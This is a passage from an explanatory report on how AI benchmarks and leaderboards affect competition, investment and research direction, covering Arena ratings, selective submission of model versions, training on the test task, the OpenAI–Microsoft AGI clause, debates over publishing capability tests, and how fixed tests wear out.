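Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. Across 106 changes of flagship model by 12 developers, a developer improved on average by 4.8 points more in a category for each extra 10 points it had trailed the best rival there. The researchers estimated that luck would account for about 1 of those 4.8 points, because an unluckily low rating makes both the gap and the later improvement look bigger.

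Overall ratings moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, and its lead over the 50th shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the top rose to 2.4 times its earlier level.

Raman and colleagues measured use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the text. Use also spread out among developers, whose effective number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Ten equally popular developers have an effective number of ten, but the number is lower if one of them gets most of the business. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, since they have chosen a service that makes switching between models easy.

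The researchers do not claim that leaderboards caused any of this. Developers also read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and buy similar chips, all of which could narrow the gaps. No comparable group of developers competed without a public ranking.

### Choosing the version that voters prefer

A developer can also raise its rating by picking which version of a model to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million Arena comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Arena let some companies test many unreleased versions in private and publish a score for only one. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 in the first three months of that year, and no academic laboratory tested any.

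Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor on Arena. They began to investigate after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models to users less often than rival models. Working for a competitor gave them a stake in the outcome, but it also let them run experiments on the site.

They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unsurprising, but a company that published only the higher rating would gain several places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

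The benefit of luck grows with the number of attempts. If chance shifted each rating with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect for versions of varying quality, but the paper reports the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

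In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, and argued that the bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. If a company had tested more than 10 models at once, LMArena said it would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. It also promised to state openly that every developer may test several versions.

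Fresh votes do remove the effect of luck. Entering extra models also helps a developer less when there are many votes, according to *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026). The paper also studies a rule for when votes are few. Each developer ranks its own models, and no model may score above one that its developer ranked higher. The luckiest of several copies then gains nothing unless the developer picked it in advance. But a good model's score also suffers if the model ranked above it is unlucky, so developers may have a reason to misreport their rankings.

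Collecting more votes cannot correct for a company's decision to build a model for voters' tastes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Arena's statement that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version that the public could download to its leaderboard. Willison objected that Arena's first reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion* ignored the incentive Arena gave companies to submit dozens of models and choose the winner.

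Developers also had unequal access to the requests that visitors typed. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with freely available weights received a combined 29.7%. Companies got more data if they entered more versions or if Arena showed their models more often.

To estimate how much such data helps, the researchers trained models on a fixed number of examples and varied how many came from Arena. They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of difficult requests from the same source. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9%, more than twice as many. Arena's requests come from real people, so a model that handles them better is probably more useful to similar people, but the same training brought only limited benefits on other tasks.

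### Preparing for a kind of question

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) describes a practice subtler than contamination, in which developers use their knowledge of a test to choose training material. For example, a company might add thousands of multiple-choice questions because a popular test uses that format, even if none of those questions appear in the test. The researchers call this training on the test task and regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

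A study compared 56 language models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models that had used the same amount of computing power. It looked as though developers had learned to train models more efficiently.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little. The remaining difference between older and newer models was small and not statistically significant. The ranking of individual models also changed considerably.

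When the researchers gave the extra training to only some of the older models, those models outscored the rest by a margin similar to the original gap. Giving the rest the same training closed the gap again.

Memorised answers would not easily explain these results. On two other tests, of school science and common sense, newer models did no better than older ones until the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The newer models seem to have been better at that format.

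How much this matters depends on how the score is used. The preparation is useful to someone who wants a model to solve school mathematics problems, but it may mislead someone who reads the score as a sign of wider ability, because it may not help with anything else. Although the models in the study are now old, developers still have an incentive to prepare for well-known tests.

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, model this incentive as a game in which developers care only about their place in the ranking and the effort of preparing for the test. If the better of two models is only slightly ahead, the developer in second place can overtake it with a little training for the test. The leader responds by training slightly more, which wastes its rival's effort. The rival would then rather not train, so the leader no longer needs to either, and the cycle can begin again.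 They prove that the competition never settles if moving up a place is worth more than the effort it takes.

Their solution is for the evaluator to give every model the same practice before the test. Early practice helps much more than later practice, so a developer who has secretly prepared keeps little of the advantage. The researchers used five models of different sizes from one family to estimate how much extra training it would take to change the ranking on a test of pronoun use. The estimate was 18 steps (144 examples) without shared practice and 384,668 steps (about 3 million examples) after every model had practiced for 3,000 steps. The second figure comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the 3,000 steps the researchers ran, so it is only a sign that overtaking another model takes much more training after shared practice.

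Equal practice would be difficult to use in a test of AGI. The evaluator would need enough computing power to train every model, and companies may refuse the necessary access. Many tasks also have too little practice material. And if the test is meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, practice would weaken it by making the problems more familiar.

### Would private tests redirect effort?

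Evaluators can instead hide the test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, several kinds of investor, a regulator and the press. In some runs, language models made the decisions for the developers, investors and regulator; in others, fixed rules did. Each run covered 40 simulated months, during which the number of benchmarks grew from four to 13.

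Every developer has a level of ability in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting independently. Each benchmark weights these areas differently, and developers estimate the weights from the scores they receive. On average, the benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than customers do. Developers who follow the scores therefore invest in a different mix of abilities from the one customers need.

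Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a developer's benchmark score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs most resembled that benchmark. In the runs with language models, switching from public to private tests narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In the runs with fixed rules, the switch narrowed the gap on nine.

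The gap between test scores and customers' satisfaction could widen because the simulated private tests weighted the six areas slightly differently from the public ones. In a simplified version of the clinical test, suppose a developer scores 80 in reasoning and 50 in knowledge. Its overall score is 60.5 on a public test that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, and 65 on a private test that weights them equally. If customers' satisfaction stays at 55, the gap grows from 5.5 to 10, although the developer's abilities have not changed.

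Secrecy alone did not consistently widen the gap on any benchmark when the private tests had the same weights as the public ones. So evaluators who keep a test secret also need to check that it measures the same mix of abilities as the public version. The result depends on weights the researchers chose, and they present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a prediction about any real market.

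Private tests also did little to change what developers worked on. In the runs with fixed rules, Dave and colleagues separated the effect of scoring the same abilities differently from the effect of developers acquiring different abilities, and found that scoring accounted for at least 93% of the shift in the gap. The choice of benchmarks affected investment more, because developers invested in the areas that the whole collection of benchmarks rewarded.

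### Direction of effort and speed of progress

A change in what developers work on can look like faster progress. On MMLU and GSM8K, newer models seemed to get more ability from the same computing power, but the difference disappeared when all the models received the same preparation for the tests. Someone forecasting AGI from the original scores would have wrongly concluded that progress had sped up.

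Arena's ratings are relative, so they do not measure how fast models improve either. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change any predicted vote. The gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model could shrink because the followers improved faster or because the leader improved more slowly.

The games cannot show whether a contest increases investment, because their assumptions guarantee that it does. In the game of Raman and colleagues, developers have no reason to invest except to win comparisons. Real developers also want to sell products and would improve them without a leaderboard. In the two-skill example, the new weights moved most of the work from one skill to the other, while total investment fell by about a tenth. If AGI requires the neglected skill, the favoured one could improve faster without AGI coming any sooner.

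So the value of redirected effort depends on how much it improves abilities the score doesn't measure. Training on Arena's requests improved performance on other tasks only slightly, while practice with multiple-choice questions improved performance on other multiple-choice tests. A measure of AGI would cover many more tasks, so preparing for it might teach models more general skills, or developers might prepare them for each part separately.

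## Does a visible score attract investment, and should it be withheld for that reason?

A shared score can lead a developer to move money from one skill to another without spending more in total. It could also bring in new money by persuading investors that AI is further along than they had thought. Share prices respond when companies release AI models, but it is hard to tell whether investors are reacting to the scores or to the products. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI think the risk of attracting money is a good reason not to publish tests of what AI can do. The strength of their argument depends largely on how much investment can still grow.

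### Do investors respond to scores?

Much of the evidence is anecdotal. Executives quote benchmark results to shareholders, and OpenAI reported a string of them for GPT-6 Astra. This shows what companies think will impress investors, but investors can also try the product and look at its sales. Singh and colleagues write that benchmarks heavily influence funding decisions, but their experiments on Arena did not measure funding. Dave and colleagues built a simulated market in which investors consider benchmark scores, customer adoption, press coverage and past incidents. High scores attract investment in the simulation, which gives developers more reason to chase them. The researchers built this link into the simulation, so its results can't show whether real investors behave the same way.

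Stock market data come closer to measuring the effect on investment. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares the share returns of companies with high and low exposure to AI around 29 model releases from leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek) and 36 from others. After adjusting for movements in the whole market, the highly exposed companies returned about 1.1 percentage points more than the less exposed ones over the three trading days around a leading developer's release, and about 0.3 points more around the other releases.

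Investors therefore seem to distinguish important releases from minor ones, and scores may help them do so. But a release also brings a new product, new prices and a lot of publicity. About 0.4 of the 1.1 points came on the day before the release, when the company would not normally have published its scores. Leaks or chance could explain that.

DeepSeek's R1 model gives a reason to doubt that scores alone matter much. The Chinese company released the model and its benchmark results on 20 January 2025. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after figures on the model's use and outside analyses had circulated. Market commentators also attributed part of the reaction to DeepSeek's claim that it had trained the model at unusually low cost. If good models need less computing power, investors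 may expect chipmakers to sell fewer chips, whatever the models score.

The same study found an almost immediate reaction to a later Chinese model, Kimi K3. Shares in Zhipu AI, a Chinese competitor, fell by 35.1% during the period the study examined. An impressive model can therefore take money away from rival developers as well as attract it to the industry. Other important news came out during both periods, so the study can't attribute all of either reaction to the models.

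A cleaner test would use scores published separately from a model's release, such as an independent tester's result weeks later or a correction to an old score. If share prices or private funding then changed, the new product couldn't explain the change.

### Who pays for the leaderboard?

Investors have put money into the company that runs the best-known leaderboard. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports that Arena, then called LMArena, had tripled its valuation in the seven months since it raised $100 million in May 2025. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) puts its valuation at $3.1 billion by October 2026. In the nine months between those two valuations, its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 million to more than $100 million.

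Arena earns its money from a paid evaluation service, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Investors valued it at about 57 times its annualised revenue in January and at no more than 31 times in October. Revenue had grown faster than the valuation, so revenue growth could explain the higher valuation without any special enthusiasm for leaderboards among investors.

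Arena's revenue shows that companies will pay to have AI models evaluated, but not why. Some may want to improve their models or choose a supplier, and others may hope that a good result will impress investors. The revenue also shows that the owner of a consensus measure of AGI could earn a lot from it, and so would have a reason to keep AI companies happy.

### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract in which valuable rights depended on whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". According to Huxiu, Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared AGI. The clause was meant to protect OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, by preventing one company from owning AGI.

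The definition in OpenAI's charter, based on economically valuable work, was too vague to settle a commercial dispute. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by the news site The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

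Accounts of the test differ slightly. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profits as a requirement on top of outperforming people at work, while Huxiu describes them as a second way to trigger the clause. Either way, OpenAI was far from reaching the figure at the time. The Decoder notes that it was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

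The contract included a number, but applying it still required judgement because the reported wording refers to the ability to generate profits. OpenAI could have argued that a system qualified years before the money came in. Microsoft could have replied that nobody knows how much a system can earn before it does so.

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare this prematurely. By then Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion. The two companies changed the arrangement on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. The announcement did not name the panel's members or specify the evidence they would use.

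OpenAI had much to gain from the panel's approval, which would have ended its revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights. But on 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms that made the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

| What Microsoft had | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032 |
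| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | None; the licence is non-exclusive |
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied. Two months earlier, the companies had jointly stated that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. Huxiu declines to guess at their motives, since companies change contracts for many commercial reasons. Still, the companies had tried a board's decision, a profit figure and a panel of experts before settling on calendar dates, which neither side can dispute.

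The history does not show that a definition of AGI attracts investment. Microsoft invested despite a clause that would have reduced its rights if OpenAI achieved AGI. The reported profit test presumably made this risk easier to accept, because the clause would take effect only once OpenAI's systems were able to generate enough profit to pay the early investors in full.

With the trigger gone, OpenAI's executives could speak about AGI more freely. According to Huxiu, they gave three different answers on whether the company had reached AGI within ten days around the launch of Astra. Greg Brockman announced the AGI era. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI was not quite there but by the end of 2026 would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had come 80% of the way. Under the terms in force until April, a formal declaration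 of AGI would have sent the question to the panel, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have depended on the panel's decision.

### The objection to a public target

In 2022 the forecasting website Metaculus proposed an annual event to test the most general AI systems available. Its staff would change the tasks each year without telling developers what to expect, so that nobody could train a system for them. The test would rank systems by generality instead of declaring whether any of them was AGI. Forecasters would predict the next year's results and learn quickly whether they had been right. Metaculus also planned to publicise the event widely.

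One commenter objected that "humans are good at making numbers go up", so researchers would try to raise a well-publicised score and AI would improve faster than it otherwise would. The commenter held this view weakly, as did at least three other people working at or associated with the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Changing the tasks every year would not answer the objection, because developers can compete on a test without seeing the questions. Metaculus called the concern valid and said that it should study the consequences, probably with the help of forecasts, before going ahead.

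The same disagreement came up again in February 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. Guthmann (2026), in *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, asked whether capability tests do more good than harm. They improve forecasts, help people prepare defences, and could warn the public of danger, but they may also speed up AI development. Guthmann was unsure whether they attract investment, since a test can reduce excitement as well as create it.

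Michael Dickens replied that faster development was by far the biggest drawback, because tests could make progress more obvious to investors and help companies learn how to build more powerful systems. He also doubted that test results serve as warnings, because people with power had ignored earlier ones. For example, he said, Anthropic and OpenAI had released models even after finding that the models might cross thresholds for helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Nick Laing agreed that testing was probably harmful on balance and thought it could be worthwhile only if it led to a slowdown or a change in policy.

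Dickens guessed that politicians respond more to obvious abilities, such as writing good computer code, than to benchmark scores. If that is right, investors might too, and publishing a score would do little to attract money. The critics can be right about both politicians and investors only if investors follow scores more closely than politicians do. That is possible, since investors have money at stake, but the delayed reaction to DeepSeek R1 gives it little support.

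### How a year could become half a year

Even if a score attracts investment, it may bring AGI forward by less than the initial boost. One estimate from the online debate is that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring AGI forward by about half a year. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used the same ratio in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals (later renamed METR), a group that tests AI models and whose creation he had encouraged.

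The reasoning is that some of the progress would have happened later anyway. If companies respond to a good score by buying every advanced chip on the market, they can train bigger models within a year. For the next improvement, they have to wait for manufacturers to make more chips, and for the one after that, for new factories. Training researchers and developing products also take time. Excitement about AI can speed up each of these steps, but by less than a year each.

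Early investment also uses up the easiest improvements. Christiano imagines a larger research community training GPT-4 in 2012, for $250 million, on many more of that period's slower computers. AI would have been far ahead of schedule, but the next steps would have been harder, because developers would already have been spending so much that they couldn't easily spend more.

If a is the initial advance and c is the share of it that slower progress later gives back, then

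time by which AGI comes sooner = a × (1 − c)

Christiano's best guess for c was 0.5, but he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. His figures were for improvements to language model agents (systems that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps), so applying them to an AGI score is questionable. The last row below uses invented figures to show what might happen if investment were already near its limit.

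| Case | Initial advance | Share given back | AGI comes sooner by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 12 months | 50% | 6 months |
| Lowest share given back | 12 months | 0% | 12 months |
| Highest share given back | 12 months | 90% | About 1 month |
| Investment near its limit | 2 months | 10% | About 2 months |

When investment is near its limit, a good score attracts less new money, and each extra dollar achieves less because chips and trained researchers are scarce. This makes the initial advance smaller, but the share of it later lost to slower progress may also fall. An advance slows later progress mainly by using up growth that would have come later, and an area that already receives heavy investment has less of that growth left. Christiano therefore expected the share to be lower in such areas and said it could even be negative. A score would then speed up AI only a little, but most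 of that speedup would last.

He thought in 2023 that the most enthusiastic developers were already running into these shortages. Investment has grown enormously since then, so the last row probably describes the present better than the original estimate does. Even that row may overstate the effect critics fear, because one more score is unlikely to make AI look much better to people who use it every day. If the score disappointed them, investment could fall and AGI could come later.

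The estimate also assumes that success now makes later progress harder. Success could instead make later progress easier by drawing in new companies and students, whose results attract still more money. A year's advance might then bring AGI forward by a year or more. Christiano acknowledged this view but thought the previous decade of AI research was evidence against it. There is no settled way to measure c, so the half-year figure is an informed guess.

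### Is it bad to lose time now?

Bringing AGI forward by six months is not necessarily as harmful as it sounds, according to Christiano, because time is worth more when AI is more powerful. Safety researchers can then study failures in real systems instead of imagining them, and governments take the subject more seriously. He guessed that an extra day at that stage is worth about two days now. If a score costs a year now and slower progress gives back half a year later, the loss and the gain cancel out:

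net loss = 1 − (0.5 × 2) = 0

The result depends heavily on both guesses. If slower progress gives back only 20% of the year, the net loss is 0.6 of a year at present values. If it gives back half but later time is worth three times as much, the net gain is half a year. The calculation concerns the dangers of AI and doesn't change the earlier result that AGI would arrive six months sooner.

Christiano also considered the benefits of knowing what AI can do. Companies may take too few precautions if they underestimate their own systems, and he thought governments would respond more strongly to clear evidence than investors would. People who build language models already have a good sense of what they can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information are five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

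Dickens's examples count against this estimate. If companies release a model after their own tests have raised concerns, and governments do nothing, publishing the results has not made anyone safer. Christiano expected information about capabilities to be a very important driver of policy, and later events can test this part of his argument most easily.

### Who needs the score to be public?

Defenders of public benchmarks point out that AI companies have internal tests, so they don't need scores published by outsiders to find their models' weaknesses. Withholding public tests would therefore leave the public less informed without slowing the companies much.

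Developers already run internal tests, which is a good reply to the worry that new tests help them improve their models, at least for abilities they already measure well. A new test could still help them if it measured something they had neglected or struggled to measure. Public results also show competitors which methods are working. The concern about investment remains, because outside investors can't normally see internal test results.

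Governments have their own reasons to want public tests. A law that restricts powerful AI needs a threshold, and a test result can provide one. This can also make agreement easier, because a politician who doubts that AI will become dangerous might still vote for a rule that applies only if a model passes a certain test. Guthmann adds that countries would need ways to measure AI to check that others were obeying an international treaty, though it is unclear whether the United States and China want such a treaty.

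A legal threshold needs to match the danger the law is meant to prevent. A rule about biological weapons requires a test of whether a model can help someone make them, and the model's score for drawing or writing stories is irrelevant. Most laws with such thresholds would not need an agreed measure of AGI. A treaty limiting general AI would be an exception, because the countries that signed it would have to agree on what they were limiting.

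Governments could also receive the results in confidence. This would keep them from investors, but also from independent researchers, who might notice that a test was badly designed or that a company had chosen which version of its model to submit. Publishing the score while keeping the questions secret, as Metaculus proposed, is a better compromise if the main worry is that developers will train on the test, though it would not satisfy people who mainly worry that scores attract investment.

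The case for withholding an AGI score because it might attract investment looks weak while AI companies can raise huge sums without one. There would be a stronger case for withholding a detailed test that showed developers how to fix a flaw in their systems, because more money does not automatically provide that knowledge.

### Using metrics to draw researchers into safety

If a metric speeds up work on whatever it measures, people could use metrics to speed up AI safety research. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, by Dan Hendrycks with help from Thomas Woodside, makes this case. It argues that anyone who wants to influence machine learning or start a new branch of it should define a metric that tracks progress on their problem, then turn it into a benchmark that researchers want to use.

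Most of their advice is practical. A benchmark should produce a single score with a clear minimum and maximum. It should have enough questions, usually a few thousand, to detect an improvement of 1%. Current systems should do badly on it, because researchers see little left to do when the best score is already 90%. Its authors should also provide software that is easy to run and show that a new method can raise the score.

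They warn that a single serious flaw can make researchers ignore a benchmark. If a benchmark needs five qualities to succeed, and has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, it has only a 33% chance of getting all five. Popularity also attracts more users, so a slightly better new benchmark may never catch on.

*Devising ML Metrics* advises against mixing many types of data and against using human graders, because both make a benchmark harder to use. *A Definition of AGI*, which Hendrycks helped write three years later, requires both, so by that advice it would be unlikely to become a popular benchmark. A careful measure of AGI may therefore attract less research effort than a simpler and less accurate one.

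A more capable model may also score better on safety metrics without being safer. Ai2 found that scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, mostly followed general reasoning ability. If a company raised its BBQ score by making its model better at reasoning, researchers who had hoped to draw effort into safety would have drawn it into capability instead. To avoid this, researchers could compare models of similar general ability, or choose problems that do not shrink as models become more capable.

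Commercial evaluators have started to publish safety scores too. When Arena announced its funding in October 2026, it also released an Alignment Index, which is meant to measure how far AI departs from human values in real use. If Hendrycks and Woodside are right, a prominent safety score should lead developers to spend more on safety. Researchers could test this by comparing developers' publications and spending on problems the index covers with those on similar problems it omits.

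## Can a shared measure stall progress?

Metrics draw researchers towards whatever they measure, which is why Hendrycks and Woodside want to use them for safety. This could stall AI research if everyone relied on one approach to raise a score until that approach reached its limit, or kept raising the score after it had stopped being informative. Critics have good evidence that benchmarks can narrow a field and that tests become less useful over time, but showing that either problem has slowed AI progress so far is much harder.

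### How AI research came to rely on one approach

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) traced how AI research narrowed. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI venues. They estimated how quickly new papers appeared for each of five approaches to AI. They divided the field's history into three eras.

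Until the late 1980s, schools of AI research disagreed about what intelligence was and had no accepted way to settle the question. Some wanted to write down rules of logic, while others wanted to imitate human reasoning or the brain. According to an official history that Koch and Peterson quote, DARPA's managers judged progress partly from the "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at researchers' presentations.

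The second era began with DARPA's common task method. In the first speech recognition contest, in 1987, a statistical method that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering" narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical method won decisively, so a crude score settled an argument that years of debate had left open.

Several approaches still coexisted for the next 25 years. Data and computing power were scarce, so no approach could pull far ahead on accuracy. Reviewers and theorists also cared about qualities other than accuracy. Many papers plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data got credit for it. Tables of accuracy alone later replaced most of these plots.

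The third era followed AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest. The number of papers on neural networks rose sharply from 2013, while the number on the other approaches stayed roughly level and so became a smaller share of the field. Koch and Peterson argue that when researchers need a record score to publish at a top venue, their safest choice is to make small improvements to the current best method. Companies had a similar incentive. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power was the easiest option, because it guaranteed some improvement, whereas a breakthrough was unpredictable.

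*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes how this pattern can reinforce itself. Benchmarks reward accuracy, and large neural networks excel at it. It is hard to see how these networks reach their answers, so reviewers have little besides the score to judge them by and rely on benchmarks even more.

Koch and Peterson list serious drawbacks. Large networks are hard to explain and use enormous amounts of data and electricity, and only rich companies can train the biggest ones. But their study is also some of the best evidence in favor of benchmarks. They conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because outsiders began setting its goals and its narrow tests. They even suggest that the monoculture is bringing the field closer to its original dream of general AI.

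Their timeline makes it difficult to blame benchmarks alone for the narrowing. Benchmarks had been in use for 25 years before one approach took over, around 2012, when data and suitable chips became more available. The ImageNet benchmark also helped neural networks regain favour. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says the field might have taken many more years to accept them without such tests.

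The predicted stall has not happened either. François Chollet told Koch and Peterson that larger models had been giving diminishing returns for years and that "at some point we will have to explore new things". Since then, language models have gone from struggling with arithmetic to solving famous open problems in mathematics. Some of this progress came from new training methods, so it does not prove that scale alone was enough, but a field built around neural networks has clearly kept progressing.

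An agreed measure of AGI might therefore narrow the range of methods only a little further, since most developers already use similar ones. Their models have different strengths, as the Arena ratings showed, but this gives limited protection against a stall, because models that are good at different tasks can still share a design and its limits.

### Ideas that score badly before they become useful

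Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that reliance on benchmarks imposes an "exaptation tax", because researchers abandon ideas that score badly today. In biology, exaptation is the reuse of a trait for a new function. For example, small bones that were once part of the jaw now carry sound in the ears of mammals. They think ideas also find new uses if they survive long enough.

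A new method competes with one backed by years of tuning, tested training recipes and software. Its inventor has to recreate much of this to get a comparable score. For example, researchers tried neural networks for machine translation in 1997, but statistical methods stayed ahead until around 2014. Translation research then produced attention, a technique for working out which words in a sentence are relevant to each other. Attention became the basis of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. AlphaFold 2 also used attention to predict the shapes of proteins, though nobody had funded translation research for that purpose.

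Another example is "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014), which introduced a method where one neural network makes images and another tries to spot the fakes. The paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and a reviewer thought it might not be strong enough for the conference. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

These examples are weaker evidence against benchmarks than they seem, because all the ideas survived. Lotfi and colleagues also attribute the delay in neural translation largely to a lack of data, computing power and good training methods, so more enthusiasm in 1997 might not have helped much. Better evidence would come from ideas that disappeared and later had to be reinvented. Such cases are hard to find, since few people remember abandoned ideas.

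How much concentrating on one approach delays progress depends on how quickly researchers could develop the neglected one later. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and AGI needs two approaches. The popular one requires 4,000 researcher-years and the unpopular one 3,000. If everyone finishes the popular approach and then switches, the work takes 4 + 3 = 7 years. Dividing the researchers between the two would be no faster.

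Now suppose that only 300 people can usefully work on the unpopular approach at once, perhaps because each experiment depends on the last. That approach then takes ten years, even if more people are available. Pursuing both approaches side by side takes ten years in total, compared with 14 if they are pursued in turn. But if the unpopular approach turns out to be unnecessary, dividing the effort delays the result, because 700 researchers need 5.7 years for work that all 1,000 could have finished in four.

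Lotfi and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 million papers which found that AI tools increase individual researchers' output but narrow the range of themes they study. The tools might still make neglected ideas easier to explore. Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but they also propose long-term funding, several kinds of evaluation, and protected places to publish work that no existing test can score. A field could adopt all of these proposals and still have an agreed measure of AGI.

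### How a fixed test wears out

Even if everyone is working on the right approach, a test becomes less informative as models improve. Esposito and Zhang model this in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. A question tells the best models apart only if its difficulty is close to their ability. If it is much easier, they all get it right, and if it is much harder, they all get it wrong. A question also becomes less useful when developers have seen it or trained for its format. In symbols, with θ for a question's difficulty, c for the ability of the leading models and z for the question's exposure on a scale from 0 to 1,

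information from a question = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

The function φ is highest when θ = c and falls away on both sides. Adding up the information from all the questions, with a weight for each, gives the test's validity, B. A model's score is then

score = true ability + systematic bias + ε/B

where ε is random error. As validity falls, the error in the score grows.

Suppose a test has five equally weighted questions, of difficulty 1 to 5, that developers have not seen. A question gives one unit of information when its difficulty matches the leading models' ability, and this amount halves with each level of difference. When the models are at level 3, the validity is 1/4 + 1/2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 2.5. The table shows what happens as models improve, if ε has a standard deviation of five points. The last column compares two models whose true abilities differ by five points, assuming the errors follow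 a bell curve and any bias affects both models equally.

| Level of leading models | Validity of test | Standard error of a score | Chance that the better model scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.0 points | 96% |
| 5 | 1.94 | 2.6 points | 91% |
| 7 | 0.48 | 10.3 points | 63% |

At level 7, the test is only somewhat better than tossing a coin. On a real test, the leading models' scores would probably cluster near full marks instead of scattering at random, but they would be just as useless for telling the models apart.

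Leaked questions do the most damage when their difficulty is close to the models' ability. With models at level 5, leaking the hardest question cuts the test's validity by 52%, while leaking the easiest cuts it by 3%. Esposito and Zhang expect easy questions to leak more often, because specialists write the hard ones under controlled conditions and fewer copies of them circulate.

The obvious remedy is to write new questions, but the cost of each one is expected to rise faster and faster as the questions get harder. Many people can write a moderately difficult physics question, but few can write one that has a clear answer and that the best models still fail. For example, if a question of difficulty θ costs $100 × θ², a replacement costs $900 at level 3, $2,500 at level 5 and $4,900 at level 7.

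Test-makers may also spend too little, because they receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a new set of questions would cost $3 million and be worth $10 million to everyone who relies on the test, but its owner could earn only 20% of that value. The owner would receive $2 million and lose $1 million, even though everyone together would gain $7 million. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend public funding and independent management. They would keep the questions secret but publish the procedures for writing and scoring them.

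The assumption that costs follow the price of expert labour does not hold for every kind of test. Chollet's approach uses tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, so checking the answers does not require rare expertise. Such tasks may still get harder to find as models improve.

A worn-out test also does not stop developers from making progress, because they have their own internal tests. When an agreed measure of AGI wears out, it therefore harms public information about AI more than it harms research, unless researchers keep working on the old test because rewards still depend on it.

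### Why adding harder cases can stop helping

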